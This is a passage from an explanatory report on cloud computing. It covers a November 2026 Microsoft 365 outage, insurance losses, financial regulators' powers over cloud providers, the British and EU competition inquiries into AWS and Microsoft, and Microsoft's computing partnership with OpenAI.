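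Teams, SharePoint and the file service OneDrive could move to Microsoft's second gateway system, which is built differently, so they recovered earlier than Exchange Online, which could not. Teams chats and meetings worked for most of the outage, although many headlines said that Teams was down, according to IBTimes UK's *Microsoft Apologises for Massive Global Outage and Reveals Three Factors*. Companies that run Microsoft's email software on their own machines were unaffected (Deutscher (2026), in *Massive Microsoft outage disrupts businesses, government agencies worldwide*).

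#### Hospitals, courts and police

About 430 million people use Microsoft 365. IBTimes Australia's *Microsoft Outage Explained* (2026) reports that the outage affected hundreds of British hospitals, doctors' practices and community health services. Some of them cancelled operations or went back to paper records. The outage also disrupted urgent referrals, including some for cancer. Unity Health Toronto, a hospital group, declared an infrastructure emergency. The Philippine Supreme Court, Singapore's courts and the system that Japanese civil servants use for their daily work were also affected. Some British police forces had problems with email and online crime reporting, and told people with urgent concerns to telephone.

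Microsoft's share of cloud infrastructure spending leaves out software services like Microsoft 365, so it doesn't show how many hospitals depend on the company for email.

#### How long it lasted

Published durations of the Microsoft 365 outage range from 18 to 38 hours because people measured different things. Microsoft's times come from 365Fanatic's *Microsoft 365 outage 12 November 2026* (2026), a consultant's summary of the final report. Infobae's *Las aseguradoras calculan pérdidas de hasta USD 500 millones* (2026) reports the figure from the news site WebProNews. Howard's *Insurance Loss Estimates for Microsoft Outage Range From $100M to $700M* (2026) reports two figures from CyberCube, which models cyber risk for insurers.

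| Count | What it covers | Duration |
|---|---|---|
| CyberCube, severe disruption | Only the worst period | about 18 hours |
| Microsoft, impact | 16:20 UTC on 12 November to 16:10 the next day | 23 h 50 min |
| WebProNews | The same end, but a start about six hours earlier | about 30 hours |
| Microsoft, resolution | From 16:20 UTC on 12 November until it declared the incident closed at 04:15 on 14 November | 35 h 55 min |
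| CyberCube, whole event | Everything, including the recovery | about 38 hours |

Microsoft's figure of just under 24 hours is the best measure of how long customers were affected. Microsoft spent most of the later hours monitoring and delivering the backlog of email.

### Why insurers expected to pay so little

The credit rating agency Morningstar DBRS estimated insured losses at $300–500 million while the effects were still unfolding, and its analyst warned that the figure could change with the length of the outage. CyberCube thought the total would most likely be under $100 million, with $350 million as a cautious upper limit. The highest estimate was $700 million. Howard attributes it to the insurance broker Acrisure, but Báo Mới's *Sự cố Microsoft 365* attributes it to the risk-modelling firm Kovrr.

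All of these estimates are far below the total economic losses, which Anderson Economic Group, a consultancy, put at about $7 billion. Even by Morningstar's estimate, insurers would cover only 4–7% of that. Some policies cover only attacks, not technical faults like this one. Most also have a waiting period, typically four hours for small firms and 12 or more for large ones, according to the reinsurance broker Marsh Re. A large firm that lost $10,000 an hour for 24 hours, with a 12-hour wait and a policy that pays only for the time after it, could claim $120,000 of its $240,000 loss. The same firm could have claimed nothing for the London outage, which lasted about six hours.

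A claimant also has to prove that it lost income rather than received it later, which is hard after an email outage. A shop that sells through promotional emails may be able to show lost sales, but an office that answered its messages on Monday instead of Friday has mostly lost working time. For comparison, CyberCube estimated insured losses of $400 million to $1.5 billion from the 2024 CrowdStrike failure, in which a faulty security software update crashed entire Windows computers.

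### Failures on systems outside the public cloud

The day after the Microsoft outage began, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) halted takeoffs nationwide. A telecommunications failure had hit its air traffic control centres, and airlines cancelled 12,462 flights that day, according to *Six days, six outages* (Kerravala, 2026). A routine replacement of routers, the machines that direct network traffic, triggered the failure (CityNews, *The Outage Flu of 2026*, 2026). On 16 November, JPMorgan Chase customers could not log in or move money for much of the day. The bank blamed a software bug in systems on its own premises. Customers of other banks also had problems sending money to or from Chase.

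The two failures show that an organisation can avoid the public cloud and still have a long outage, and that services can be concentrated without a cloud provider. The United States has one air traffic control system, and a large share of American payments start or end at Chase, so a fault in either affects millions of people. Moving the FAA's routers or Chase's payment software to AWS might have prevented these faults, but just as many people would have depended on the two systems.

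But they are poor evidence that renting and owning are equally risky. Newspapers report outages that affect many people and rarely cover a firm whose only server breaks down, so one week's headlines can't show how often either kind of system fails. Measuring that would take downtime records from many similar firms, some renting and some not.

The outages also don't show that sharing a provider is harmless. Customers locked out of Chase could pay with a card from another bank, but the London fault disrupted several competing banks on the same morning. The Microsoft outage reached 74 countries and territories and hit hospitals, courts and police together. CityNews blames a "monoculture" for all the failures. That helps explain why each one spread so far, but it can't explain why they came so close together. The four systems had different owners and different faults, so the timing was probably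 chance.

### What supervisors can demand

Financial regulators traditionally supervised banks and left the banks to answer for their suppliers. This works poorly when hundreds of banks use the same supplier, because each bank sees only its own contract. The European Union's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied since January 2025, therefore requires banks, insurers and other financial firms to report serious technical incidents, plan how they would leave an important supplier, and keep a register of their technology contracts. It also has the EU's three financial supervisory authorities oversee the most important suppliers, and in 2025 they designated 19 companies as critical. The list includes AWS, Google Cloud and Microsoft, as well as telephone companies and owners of data-centre buildings.

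The British system is narrower. In July 2026 the Treasury named four "critical third parties": the local companies of AWS, Google Cloud, Microsoft and Oracle. The Bank of England, its Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA) and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) supervise them jointly, according to International Adviser's *UK watchdogs to oversee tech providers operating in UK financial services*.

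| | EU, under DORA | UK, critical third parties |
|---|---|---|
| Companies | 19 | 4 |
| Regulators can demand | Documents, investigations, inspections of sites | Information, stress tests, incident reports, reviews by outside experts |
| Regulators can tell a provider to change something | By recommendation | By binding order |
| Penalties | Daily fines for withholding information or refusing inspection | Public criticism, or a ban on supplying financial firms |
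| Last resort | National supervisors can make banks stop using the provider | The ban |

The EU can fine a provider up to 1% of its average daily worldwide sales for each day it obstructs supervisors, for up to six months. For a company with sales of €100 billion a year, that is at most about €2.7 million a day, or roughly €500 million over six months. A provider that has an outage but hands over every document would not be fined.

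Both systems leave the banks responsible to their own customers. Revolut is accountable for the missing card payments, although its staff could not have known how Google had wired the voltage sensors.

### Whether the regulators used their powers

After the London outage, the FCA and the PRA requested more information from Google. In a live blog reposted in Formosa Deportiva's *Google Cloud outage*, the Guardian called the outage the first major test of the British powers and noted that Google has to report major incidents and prove that it runs proper stress tests. The European Banking Authority, one of the EU's three supervisors, also contacted Google to assess the effect on European banks, and a committee of MPs asked the Bank of England and the FCA how they were responding and how much money people might have lost (UA.News' *European regulators ask Google about outage that hit banks*).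 It is not clear whether any regulator has ordered Google to change anything.

Google has since promised to check the controllers at similar sites and to make staff practise switching the power by hand twice in every shift. A regulator might have asked for much the same. It could usefully add an independent check that the work is done, and a test of whether Google's services really switch between zones when one goes down. Customers can't run that test because they can't turn off a zone.

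It is also unclear whether financial regulators acted against Microsoft after November. Microsoft is on both lists, but most of the British rules concern services whose failure could threaten financial stability, and it is debatable whether email is one of them. During the outage, firms in Taiwan confirmed some trades by fax and one institution cancelled a bond buyback, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *عطل «مايكروسوفت» يكلّف شركات التأمين ما يصل إلى 500 مليون دولار*. These disruptions were awkward but much less serious than millions of people being unable to pay. On 24 November the British regulators opened a consultation, due to close on 19 January 2027, on how to recover the cost of their oversight (Financial News' *Regulators seek views on how to recover cost of overseeing cloud providers* (2026)). Critical providers in the EU already pay oversight fees.

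Both systems exist to protect the financial sector, so neither was written for the courts, hospitals and police forces that lost service in October and November. Within finance, the most useful part may be the EU's contract registers. After the London outage, Scott Dawson, who runs the payments company DECTA UK, asked how many banks know whether their backup supplier uses the same Google infrastructure as their main one. A bank may be unable to find out, but a regulator with every bank's register can at least see which suppliers appear in many of them.

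Regulators will find their strongest powers the hardest to use. If Britain banned Google from serving financial firms, Revolut and its competitors would have to move their systems to another provider, probably AWS or Microsoft. Customers rarely switch providers voluntarily, and a forced move could easily disrupt payments for longer than six hours.

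## The British and European competition inquiries

Fewer than 1% of cloud customers in Britain leave their provider each year. Even at 1%, about 90% would remain after ten years. Customers may stay because they are satisfied or because leaving would cost too much. Britain's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) concluded in July 2025 that barriers to leaving were locking customers in, and the European Commission reached a similar preliminary view in June 2026.

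Ofcom, the British communications regulator, began studying the cloud market in October 2022 and referred it to the CMA a year later, according to *Cloud Services Market Investigation*. A four-person CMA inquiry group, chaired by Kip Meek, then took nearly two more years to finish the investigation.

### Market shares and profits

British customers spent £10.5 billion on infrastructure and platform services in 2024, and this spending had grown by nearly 30% a year since 2020. The CMA's *Summary of final decision* (2025) gives each provider's share as a range. The shares cover the European Economic Area as well as Britain.

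| Provider | Infrastructure services | Platform services |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 30–40% | 20–30% |
| AWS | 30–40% | 10–20% |
| Google | 5–10% | 5–10% |

Many smaller companies also sell platform services, but they run them on infrastructure from the providers in the table or their rivals, so the CMA thought these companies put little competitive pressure on the infrastructure providers.

The CMA also found that Microsoft and AWS had for years earned returns well above their cost of capital, the return that investors require. A company can do this for a while by being better than its rivals, who normally catch up. But the CMA's figures on capacity and new customers suggested that Microsoft and AWS would keep their lead.

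The CMA calculated that prices 5% above the competitive level would cost British customers about £500 million a year. It used 5% only as an illustration and did not estimate the actual overpayment. That amount, if any, is unknown.

A customer can also use a second provider alongside the first, which the industry calls multi-cloud. This is more common than switching, but mainly among large customers, and even they usually spend most of their money with one provider.

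### Egress fees

An egress fee is a charge for moving data out of a provider's cloud. The CMA calculated what each British customer of AWS, Microsoft and Google would pay, at list prices, to move all its stored data out once. It could not judge the fees by what customers actually pay, because a customer who stays with a provider to avoid the fee pays nothing.

The fees were fairly small for most customers. According to the CMA's *Appendix M*, the average customer would pay no more than 5% of its annual cloud bill in each of three years, the length of a typical contract. At least nine in ten customers would pay less than 5% a year. A few would pay much more, and the smallest customers, who spend £1,000–10,000 a year, would pay a larger share of their bill than others.

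The firm from the earlier calculation, which rents ten servers for $420,000 a year, might also store 100 terabytes with AWS. AWS's long-standing list prices for sending data to the internet are 9 cents a gigabyte for the first 10 terabytes in a month, 8.5 cents for the next 40 and 7 cents for the next 100. Moving all of it out would cost $900 + $3,400 + $3,500 = $7,800, less than 2% of the yearly rent.

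If the firm instead keeps its data at AWS and sends a fresh copy to Google every month to analyse with Google's tools, it pays the $7,800 twelve times a year, which comes to $93,600, or 22% of its rent. Egress fees are therefore a much bigger obstacle to using two providers than to switching between them.

| What the firm does | Egress fees in the first year | Share of the yearly rent |
|---|---|---|
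| Moves 100 terabytes once | $7,800 | 2% |
| Sends 100 terabytes to a second provider every month | $93,600 | 22% |

Fees for moving data out of a cloud most affect firms with a lot of data and few servers. AWS waived a fee of about $250,000 for 37signals, which was 5 cents for each of the company's five million gigabytes and about a sixth of its yearly storage bill.

Microsoft and AWS objected to the CMA's method, saying that many customers negotiate discounts on list prices and that an average weighted by spending would be lower because large customers pay proportionally less. They also pointed out that they already waived the fees for customers who left. The CMA accepted that discounts would lower the figures, but replied that a weighted average would hide what small customers face, and it found the waivers too narrow to change its conclusions. When it checked AWS's terms in 2024, a customer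 had to remove everything from its account within 60 days. Oracle complained that the CMA's percentages made the fees look too small, since a $10 million bill may put off a customer whatever share of its spending that is.

Some large customers did not name egress fees as a deciding factor. The CMA's *Appendix O Customer views on egress fees* argues that the fees may have affected these customers' behaviour anyway. That is possible, but one would also expect customers not to name the fees if other costs were larger. In its final decision, the CMA concluded that the fees discourage both switching and the use of multiple clouds, and weaken providers' incentive to compete for each other's customers.

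### Different interfaces and different skills

Much of the cost of moving is engineers' time. If the teapot shop's program stores its orders in DynamoDB, for example, the shop has to rewrite and test that part of the program before it can use a similar database from Google or Microsoft. Each provider also has its own identity and access management system, which controls what people and programs may do, so the shop has to rewrite all its permissions.

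Staff also have to learn the new provider's system. An engineer who has spent ten years on AWS knows its tools, its prices and the ways it fails, but only part of this knowledge is useful on Microsoft's cloud. The CMA found that non-transferable skills and differing interfaces make it harder for customers to compare, replace or combine providers' services. It also blamed the delay when data travels between clouds, and providers' failure to explain clearly how to work around these problems.

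If a rival offered the same computing for 10% less, the firm with the $420,000 rent would save $42,000 a year. But if the move took two engineers six months, at $200,000 a year each, their time would cost $200,000. Including the $7,800 egress fee, the firm would need almost five years to recover the cost of moving. Abolishing the fee would shorten this by about two months. Since a typical contract lasts three years, it would make sense for the firm to stay with or without the fee.

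Providers can fairly answer part of this complaint by saying that the differences are often improvements. DynamoDB would be less useful if Amazon could offer only features that every rival had. Customers told the CMA that they valued AWS's and Microsoft's new products and wanted any remedy to preserve them. The CMA still found that the technical barriers harm competition, because they tie customers to a choice that may no longer suit them.

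### Discounts for promising to spend

Large customers often promise to spend a certain amount with one provider over several years in return for a discount. Suppose a customer uses $1 million of services a year at list prices and pays $900,000 with the discount. A rival bids for a fifth of the work, which costs $200,000 at list prices. If the customer moves that work, it falls short of its promise and loses the discount on the rest, so it pays the first provider $800,000. The customer saves money only if the rival charges less than $100,000, half the list price.

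A rival that can take on half of a customer's work needs to offer a discount of only 20%. These discounts are therefore harder on a small specialist than on Google, which can take on a large part of a customer's computing.

The CMA found that these agreements were widespread and could influence where customers put their work. But it concluded that they do not harm competition in their current form, because rivals could compete against them profitably. It reached a similar conclusion about cloud credits, the free allowances that providers give to attract customers such as start-ups. Smaller providers can't match the largest credits, but the CMA found that the credits were not yet harming competition.

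### Microsoft's prices for its own software

Microsoft sells software that its rivals in cloud computing need. Many businesses run Microsoft's Windows Server and its SQL Server database, and can't easily replace them. When such a business rents a machine from AWS or Google, the provider has to buy the software licence from Microsoft and include it in the price.

The CMA found that the price AWS and Google pay for some of these products can be higher than what Microsoft charges some Azure customers. Suppose a machine costs any provider $70 a month to run. Microsoft rents it out for $75 and adds $20 for the software, so the customer pays $95. If Microsoft charges AWS $30 for the same software, AWS's costs come to $100, and it loses $5 a month if it matches Microsoft's price.

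Some Microsoft products are not available to AWS and Google under their agreements. Customers who already own licences usually can't use them on those two clouds, but Microsoft lets them use Windows Server and SQL Server licences on Azure through Azure Hybrid Benefit. The CMA found that customers use some of the products far more on Azure than on AWS or Google, and thought Microsoft's terms explained at least part of the difference.

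Microsoft replied that Amazon and Google could compete profitably for this work even under worst-case assumptions, and that the CMA had no representative evidence of harm to customers. The CMA said that a rival may make money on each sale and still be a weaker competitor than it would be on equal terms, and it thought its estimates of AWS's and Google's margins were consistent with this.

The price comparison for Windows Server covers only customers who use licences they already own, according to the CMA's *Appendix T Licensing analysis*, because Microsoft told the CMA that it could not separate what pay-as-you-go customers spend on Windows Server from what they spend on the machine. But the effect of restricting where customers can move their licences can be judged without price estimates. A business that has paid for a Windows Server licence that it can use on one cloud but not another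 has an obvious reason to choose the first, and the CMA's finding that this weakens competition is convincing.

### The providers' case

AWS said the report "disregards clear evidence of robust competition", according to ITPro's *‘Misses the mark’: Microsoft, AWS hit out at CMA cloud competition report*. Some of that evidence is good, and some has become stronger since July 2025.

Prices fell for years, partly because of competition, but costs also fell and AWS's margins grew. More recently, the CMA found that some prices had risen and others had fallen.

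Google's growth is better evidence of competition. Worldwide quarterly cloud spending rose by about $61 billion in the year to the third quarter of 2026. Google, the third-largest provider, and AWS, the largest, each took about $13 billion of the increase. The market was growing so fast that most of the spending Google won was probably new, so it could grow without persuading many customers to switch. This competition helps a company choosing where to put a new project more than one whose payroll system has run on Azure for eight years, unless the provider has to offer old and new customers the same price.

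Neoclouds such as CoreWeave, which rent out AI chips, have also entered the market, and Oracle has grown. The CMA considered this evidence of competition but was not persuaded by it. A shop that needs an ordinary server can't use a cluster of AI chips instead, and most customers renting AI chips in 2025 were AI developers. AI services have since grown to about a third of all cloud spending, so the CMA might weigh this evidence differently today.

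AWS also warned that intervention would undermine investment and make Britain "a global outlier". The inquiries have not visibly slowed the hyperscalers' worldwide spending so far, but AWS was warning about the rules that may follow, and it is impossible to tell from worldwide spending whether a company will build its next data centre in Britain or elsewhere. The CMA accepted that such investment can benefit customers but noted that it may also discourage smaller rivals from entering the market.

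### Voluntary steps instead of a formal case

The inquiry group could not impose all the remedies it wanted in a form that would adapt as technology changed. It recommended that the CMA's Board use newer powers, which let the CMA designate a company as having strategic market status in a particular activity and then set binding rules for it. The group wanted the Board to prioritise investigations of AWS and Microsoft, and called this "the only effective remedy capable of comprehensively addressing" the problems it had found.

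The Board met on 25 March 2026 and decided instead not to open the two cloud investigations for now. Its chair, Doug Gurr, who once ran Amazon's British business, had recused himself. The CMA's *Actions on cloud and business software* (2026), published on 31 March, announced the decision. The CMA would accept voluntary steps from both companies and review progress after six months.

| | AWS | Microsoft |
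|---|---|---|
| Time allowed for leaving without egress fees | 180 days, up from 90 | 180 days, up from 60 |
| Regular transfers to a second provider | At cost for UK customers | At cost on its standard route since September 2025, and now on its premium network too |
| Direct links to rivals' data centres | Google at once, Microsoft by summer | AWS by summer, Google by early 2027 |
| Requests from rivals for technical changes | Existing process | New process within six months |
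| Software licence terms | Not applicable | No material progress |

Customers can also avoid egress fees when they move a single service, rather than only when they leave Azure altogether. Microsoft had already abolished the fees for customers who moved their data to another provider or to their own machines, so those customers mainly gained more time and a choice of route. The changes apply to Azure customers in the UK, according to Microsoft's *Working constructively with the UK CMA to support customer choice* (2026).

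The firm that sends 100 terabytes to Google every month saves more from the limit on charges for regular transfers. Assuming that moving a gigabyte costs AWS 2 cents, the firm's monthly bill falls from $7,800 to $2,000. AWS's direct link to rivals also includes a free allowance, which may cover all of a small customer's transfers.

Slaughter and May's *CMA announces actions on business software and cloud services* notes that these steps are non-binding and are not formal undertakings. The CMA can't fine either company for abandoning them. But both companies promised to write the egress terms into their UK contracts, so a customer could enforce them. The Open Cloud Coalition, a trade group, urged the CMA to "take swift action" if the companies fell short, according to The Stack's *AWS, Azure offer data egress sweeteners at the point of a sword*. In *CMA decision to shelve cloud services SMS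 investigations raises questions*, the law firm Macfarlanes described the Board's choice as shelving the cloud investigations.

The Board argued that this approach would bring results sooner, and that it could still open a formal case later. It had a point about speed, because the new egress terms applied immediately to AWS's UK customers, whereas a formal investigation of Microsoft's software is taking nine months before any rules can follow. But Tech Policy Press' *UK cloud regulator opts for voluntary commitments, launches Microsoft investigation* notes that several of the steps only extend to Britain what EU law already required. They also deal mainly with egress fees, which are a small part of most customers' switching costs.

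Artificial intelligence may do more to reduce the larger part of the cost of switching, the engineers' work. Both companies now offer AI agents that help to move programs, so far mainly from customers' own machines into the cloud, and the CMA expects coding agents to reduce the work of switching at least somewhat. Amazon's *Delivering good outcomes for UK customers* says that AWS publishes all its documentation in a form that AI tools can read easily. If such tools cut the two engineers' work in the earlier example from six months to one, their time would cost about $33,000, and the move would pay for itself in less than a year. The firm would still have to check that nothing had gone missing, as 37signals did.

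### The October review and Microsoft's business software

On 16 October 2026 the CMA reported that AWS and Microsoft had removed data transfer fees for customers who change provider and reduced them for those who use several providers. Both had begun connecting their data centres to those of rivals, starting with Google. Both also let competitors and customers request better links between services, and offered AI tools for some of the technical work of switching provider.

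The CMA said more was needed. It agreed with both companies to work next on identity and access management, and on making sure that customers who design portable systems can move them. On 19 November it asked developers for evidence on both, including their use of Kubernetes, free software for running programs in containers on any provider's machines, according to the CMA's *Business software and cloud services* (2026). These issues are closer than egress fees to the barriers that make switching expensive. The CMA plans its next update for spring 2027 and has kept the option of a full cloud investigation.

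The CMA took up Microsoft's licence terms in a separate case. On 14 May 2026 it opened an investigation into whether Microsoft has strategic market status in business software, partly because it had seen no real progress on licensing since the inquiry ended. In October it proposed to designate the company. The proposal covers personal computer operating systems, office software, security software, server operating systems and databases. More than a million British businesses and public bodies use Microsoft's products in these areas, and the products have about 20 million monthly users.

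The CMA said that Microsoft's strength comes from barriers to switching and from the way its products work together. If the CMA confirms the designation, it intends to examine whether customers can freely choose which cloud to use their licences on, how Microsoft bundles security software, and whether other companies' AI tools can compete on equal terms with Microsoft's assistant, Copilot. Microsoft would be the third company under the regime, after Google and Apple.

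Microsoft disagreed, saying that all its products are open and work with others (Stanciuc, 2026, *UK watchdog says AWS and Microsoft must do more*). It also welcomed what it called a finding that its position in cloud computing does not justify designation. That reads too much into the October update, because the CMA had postponed the question of designation.

The consultation has closed, and the CMA published the responses on 2 December. It has to decide on designation by 13 February 2027, according to its *Proposed decision* (2026). Even after designation, the CMA would have to propose a specific rule, consult on it and show that it met the legal tests before it could change what AWS pays for Windows Server or let anyone move a licence. British customers will therefore wait until at least 2027 for any remedy to a problem that the inquiry group confirmed in July 2025.

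Brazil's competition authority is also investigating Microsoft's conduct in business software and cloud computing, and Japan's is looking at whether it makes combining Azure with rivals' services harder.

### The European Union's gatekeeper cases

The EU's Digital Markets Act sets standing rules for "gatekeepers", large platforms that businesses have to go through to reach their customers. A company normally qualifies by size, for example by having at least 45 million monthly users in the EU and 10,000 business users a year. The Act was designed mainly for services such as search engines, app stores and social networks. AWS and Azure don't meet the numerical thresholds because people can depend on a cloud provider without having an account with it, as someone who pays with Revolut may.

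The European Commission can designate a company as a gatekeeper even if it falls below the thresholds, but it must investigate first. It opened separate investigations into AWS and Azure on 18 November 2025, and on 25 June 2026 it announced its preliminary view that both should be gatekeepers (European Commission, *Commission reaches preliminary position that Amazon's and Microsoft's market leading cloud services*, 2026). Its reasons resemble the CMA's. Both companies have held leading positions for many years, their capacity and investment seem to have far outpaced their rivals', and their customers appear to be locked in.

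The Commission differs from the CMA on artificial intelligence. In 2025 the CMA thought that AI had not yet changed competition much. A year later the Commission said that a provider's AI tools and partnerships had become decisive when customers choose a cloud, and that AWS and Azure appeared to keep much of the new demand. Worldwide figures only partly support this, because both companies' shares of cloud spending fell slightly in the year to September 2026 while Google's rose. However, those figures do not show what happened in Europe, where the two companies' combined share is 55%, according to TechRadar's *Amazon and Microsoft might soon be forced to significantly change the way*.

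Foo reported in *EU targets Amazon, Microsoft cloud units for Big Tech “gatekeeper” rules* that gatekeepers must limit how they favour their own products, make their services work with others' and let customers take their data away. AWS and Azure would have six months after designation to comply. It is less clear how duties written for app stores would apply to a rented database. Alongside its other two investigations, the Commission opened a third into whether the existing rules suit cloud services.

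CNA's *Amazon, Microsoft cloud units to fall under new onerous Big Tech gatekeeper*, a Reuters story of 30 November 2026, reported that the Commission was about to designate both services as gatekeepers. Two people with direct knowledge expected the final decision within weeks and said it would add new conditions to the existing duties. The Commission had not announced a decision by 5 December. AWS says that competition in Europe is healthy and complains of overlapping rules. Microsoft objects that regulators are ignoring Google Cloud's growing power.

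Microsoft's objection has some merit, because Google grew faster than AWS or Microsoft in 2026, and rules that apply only to the two largest providers might help the third grow at their expense. But Google's share of European infrastructure services was at most 10% in 2024. Its customers may also benefit indirectly from the rules, since requiring AWS to make its services work with Google's would also help a Google customer who wants to add AWS.

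#### Switching charges end in January 2027

The EU's Data Act applies to cloud providers of every size. Since September 2025 it has capped charges for moving data at the provider's cost, and from January 2027 it will ban all switching charges. It also bans technical, contractual and organisational obstacles to switching.

A firm in Frankfurt that moves its 100 terabytes from AWS to Google in February 2027 will pay nothing for the transfer. A firm that sends the same data every month because it uses both providers can still be charged up to the cost of the transfer. In either case, the two engineers would still have to spend six months rewriting a program built around DynamoDB, even though the Act forbids obstacles to switching. AWS and Microsoft have agreed to extend to British customers the technical standards that the EU adopts under the Act, which may eventually reduce some of this work.

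#### A law to build more capacity in Europe

The Data Act and the Digital Markets Act make it easier to leave AWS and Microsoft, but customers who leave need another provider. In April 2025 the Commission announced plans for a Cloud and AI Development Act to help at least triple the EU's data-centre capacity within five to seven years and to provide secure EU-based clouds for some critical uses. One objection is that public bodies required to prefer European providers would have fewer companies to choose from and would probably pay more, because smaller providers have higher average costs. Another is that faster permits for data centres would also help AWS and Microsoft, which have the most money to build them, so Europe could gain a great deal of capacity and still depend on the same companies. Supporters can reply that cost is not the only consideration for a government worried that foreign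 courts could gain access to its data or that a foreign provider could withdraw its service.

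## Microsoft, OpenAI and the supply of AI computing

In 2019 OpenAI, which later released ChatGPT, agreed to use only Microsoft's cloud. By December 2026 it had promised up to $730 billion to five suppliers of computing, about a third of it to Microsoft. Cloud providers had grown by renting small pieces of their machines to thousands of customers, but they build whole data centres for individual AI companies, and in several cases they have also bought stakes in those companies.

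AI developers need computing to train models, which means running enormous amounts of text, pictures or other data through them. They also need it for inference, which means running the finished model each time somebody asks it something. Both involve many calculations that can run at the same time, so developers use specialized chips such as Nvidia's graphics processing units (GPUs).

### A supercomputer for one customer

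OpenAI began in 2015 as a non-profit research organisation. It started using Azure the next year and also worked with Google's cloud, according to GeekWire. In July 2019 Microsoft invested $1 billion and became OpenAI's exclusive cloud provider. OpenAI (2019) wrote that its work needed "a lot of capital for computational power". It thought that building a product to cover the cost would change its focus, so it planned to license some of its technology instead, with Microsoft as its preferred partner for selling it.

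Microsoft then built a supercomputer for OpenAI alone, and in 2020 ranked it among the five most powerful publicly known machines in the world. Unlike cloud services that used Xen to divide one server among many customers, training a large model joins thousands of chips into one machine for a single customer.

Microsoft invested again in March 2021, added $10 billion in January 2023 and invested more in October 2024. Its investments totalled over $13 billion, according to the CMA's merger decision, *Microsoft Corporation's partnership with OpenAI, Inc* (2025). Microsoft (2023) announced that Azure would remain OpenAI's exclusive cloud. The 2023 contract ran for about eight years and obliged OpenAI to buy a series of supercomputers that Microsoft would develop. OpenAI's computing needs grew so quickly that the two companies had to sign further computing agreements.

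### Investments that return as cloud bills

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) studied Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI and Amazon's and Google's partnerships with Anthropic. In a January 2025 report, FTC staff found that the AI developers had to spend a large part of each partner's investment on that partner's cloud, which the staff called "circular spending". According to public reports, Anthropic committed to spend at least $4 billion with Amazon and at least $3 billion with Google.

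Suppose a provider invests $1 billion in an AI company, which promises to spend $800 million of it on the provider's cloud. If supplying the computing costs the provider 61 cents per dollar it charges, as at AWS in late 2026, the provider spends $488 million to supply it. Its net outlay is $1,000 million − $800 million + $488 million = $688 million, for shares priced at $1 billion. It also reports $800 million in sales, all funded by its own investment.

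Two things reduce this advantage. FTC staff found that some developers got much larger discounts than the providers advertised, though other big customers may negotiate similar ones privately. Also, when AI chips are scarce, the provider could have rented the same machines to another customer for $800 million, so the shares cost it the full $1 billion.

One provider said publicly that a separate team had made its investment decision. The FTC's documents suggest a closer link between investment and cloud sales, since one provider listed a large cloud commitment first among its reasons for a partnership. Another reasoned that if its partner ran out of money, it could rent the machines to others or use them itself. That reasoning is sound if one developer fails because rivals have better models, but much weaker if the whole industry sells less than it expected, because the other likely customers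 would be cutting back too. Andrew Ferguson, an FTC commissioner, cautioned that the study was quick and covered only three partnerships between five companies.

Microsoft recorded $24.1 billion of revenue from OpenAI in the year to June 2026 (Prior, 2026, *Microsoft (NASDAQ: MSFT) Books $24.1 Billion From OpenAI*). That is nearly twice the $13 billion Microsoft had invested in OpenAI by the end of 2024, so most of OpenAI's payments must now come from its customers and other investors. The revenue, which includes a share of OpenAI's sales as well as rent for computing, equals about 5% of what customers worldwide paid cloud providers in those twelve months. OpenAI still owed Microsoft $6.0 billion at the end of June, or about three months of payments.

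### Why cloud providers could supply AI

By the earlier calculation, a firm should own its machines if it needs less than about three times as much computing on its busiest day as on an average day. That suggests AI developers should own theirs, since they often keep their chips busy day and night, but they had neither the money nor the time. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in April 2024 that the models then in training cost close to $1 billion each, and he expected the cost to reach $5–10 billion in 2025 and 2026. OpenAI's revenue in 2024 was about $3.5 billion.

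Cloud providers could pay for such machines out of other profits, and they already had much of what the machines needed around them.

| | Already in place | Had to be built or bought |
|---|---|---|
| Sites | Data centres, and staff who find land and get permits | Campuses that use a gigawatt or more |
| Power and cooling | Grid connections, generators, cooling | Far more electricity, and cooling for hotter machines |
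| Networks | Fibre between data centres | Very fast links between chips, and more fibre |
| Chips | Ordinary processors | AI chips, bought or designed in-house |
| Cash | Profits from cloud, software, advertising and shopping | Loans and new shares |
| Customers | Businesses whose data was already in the cloud | AI developers large enough to fill a building |

Training a large AI model splits one calculation among thousands of chips, which must constantly exchange results. Slow links between them leave expensive chips idle. A provider therefore can't put AI chips in the empty racks of an ordinary data centre and expect to train a large model there.

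Chips were the scarcest item, and in 2023 some developers waited months for servers containing them. The partnerships gave developers earlier access. FTC staff found that, in return, the providers learned what the most advanced AI systems would need, which one provider compared to having a crystal ball, and that this helped them decide where to build and what equipment to use.

Electricity has since become a serious constraint too. In June 2026 the US energy regulator ordered six regional grid operators to justify or reform their rules for connecting data centres and other large users, according to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals AI Computing Commitments Through 2045* (2026). Anthropic has promised to pay for all the grid upgrades its data centres need. A company that obtained a grid connection ten years ago does not have to queue for that connection, although one old connection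 is rarely enough for a gigawatt campus.

### What exclusivity allowed Microsoft to do

In November 2023 OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, and gave Microsoft less than an hour's notice. Microsoft offered jobs to Altman and any staff who wanted to follow him. Most of the staff threatened to accept, and Altman returned within five days. In December the CMA opened an inquiry into whether Microsoft now controlled OpenAI.

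Microsoft accepted that it had been able to influence OpenAI's policy since 2019. The CMA found that supplying computing was one of Microsoft's strongest means of influence. An AI company needs chips to train its next model and serve new customers, and OpenAI could get them only from Microsoft. The CMA concluded that this allowed Microsoft to put significant pressure on OpenAI. The arrangement had affected OpenAI's ability to sell its models and to work with companies that used other clouds. The CMA removed most of the details from the published decision for commercial reasons, so outsiders can't judge how often Microsoft applied such pressure.

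Other evidence suggested that Microsoft's influence had limits. OpenAI made a deal with Apple, raised $6.6 billion in October 2024 from investors including Thrive Capital, SoftBank and Nvidia, and decided for itself which models to develop. The CMA thought Microsoft had been influential in the board crisis but had not driven events.

The CMA closed the case on 5 March 2025. It decided that Microsoft had a high degree of influence over OpenAI but did not control it, so the CMA had no power to review the partnership as a merger. The CMA based this partly on new terms that Microsoft had announced six weeks earlier, which made OpenAI less reliant on Microsoft's computing. It added that its decision did not mean the partnership raised no competition concerns.

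### The end of exclusivity

Microsoft and OpenAI loosened their agreement three times in fifteen months. In the table, API (application programming interface) means the service that lets other companies' programs send questions to OpenAI's models. AGI (artificial general intelligence) is OpenAI's name for a future system with expert ability in more fields than any one person.

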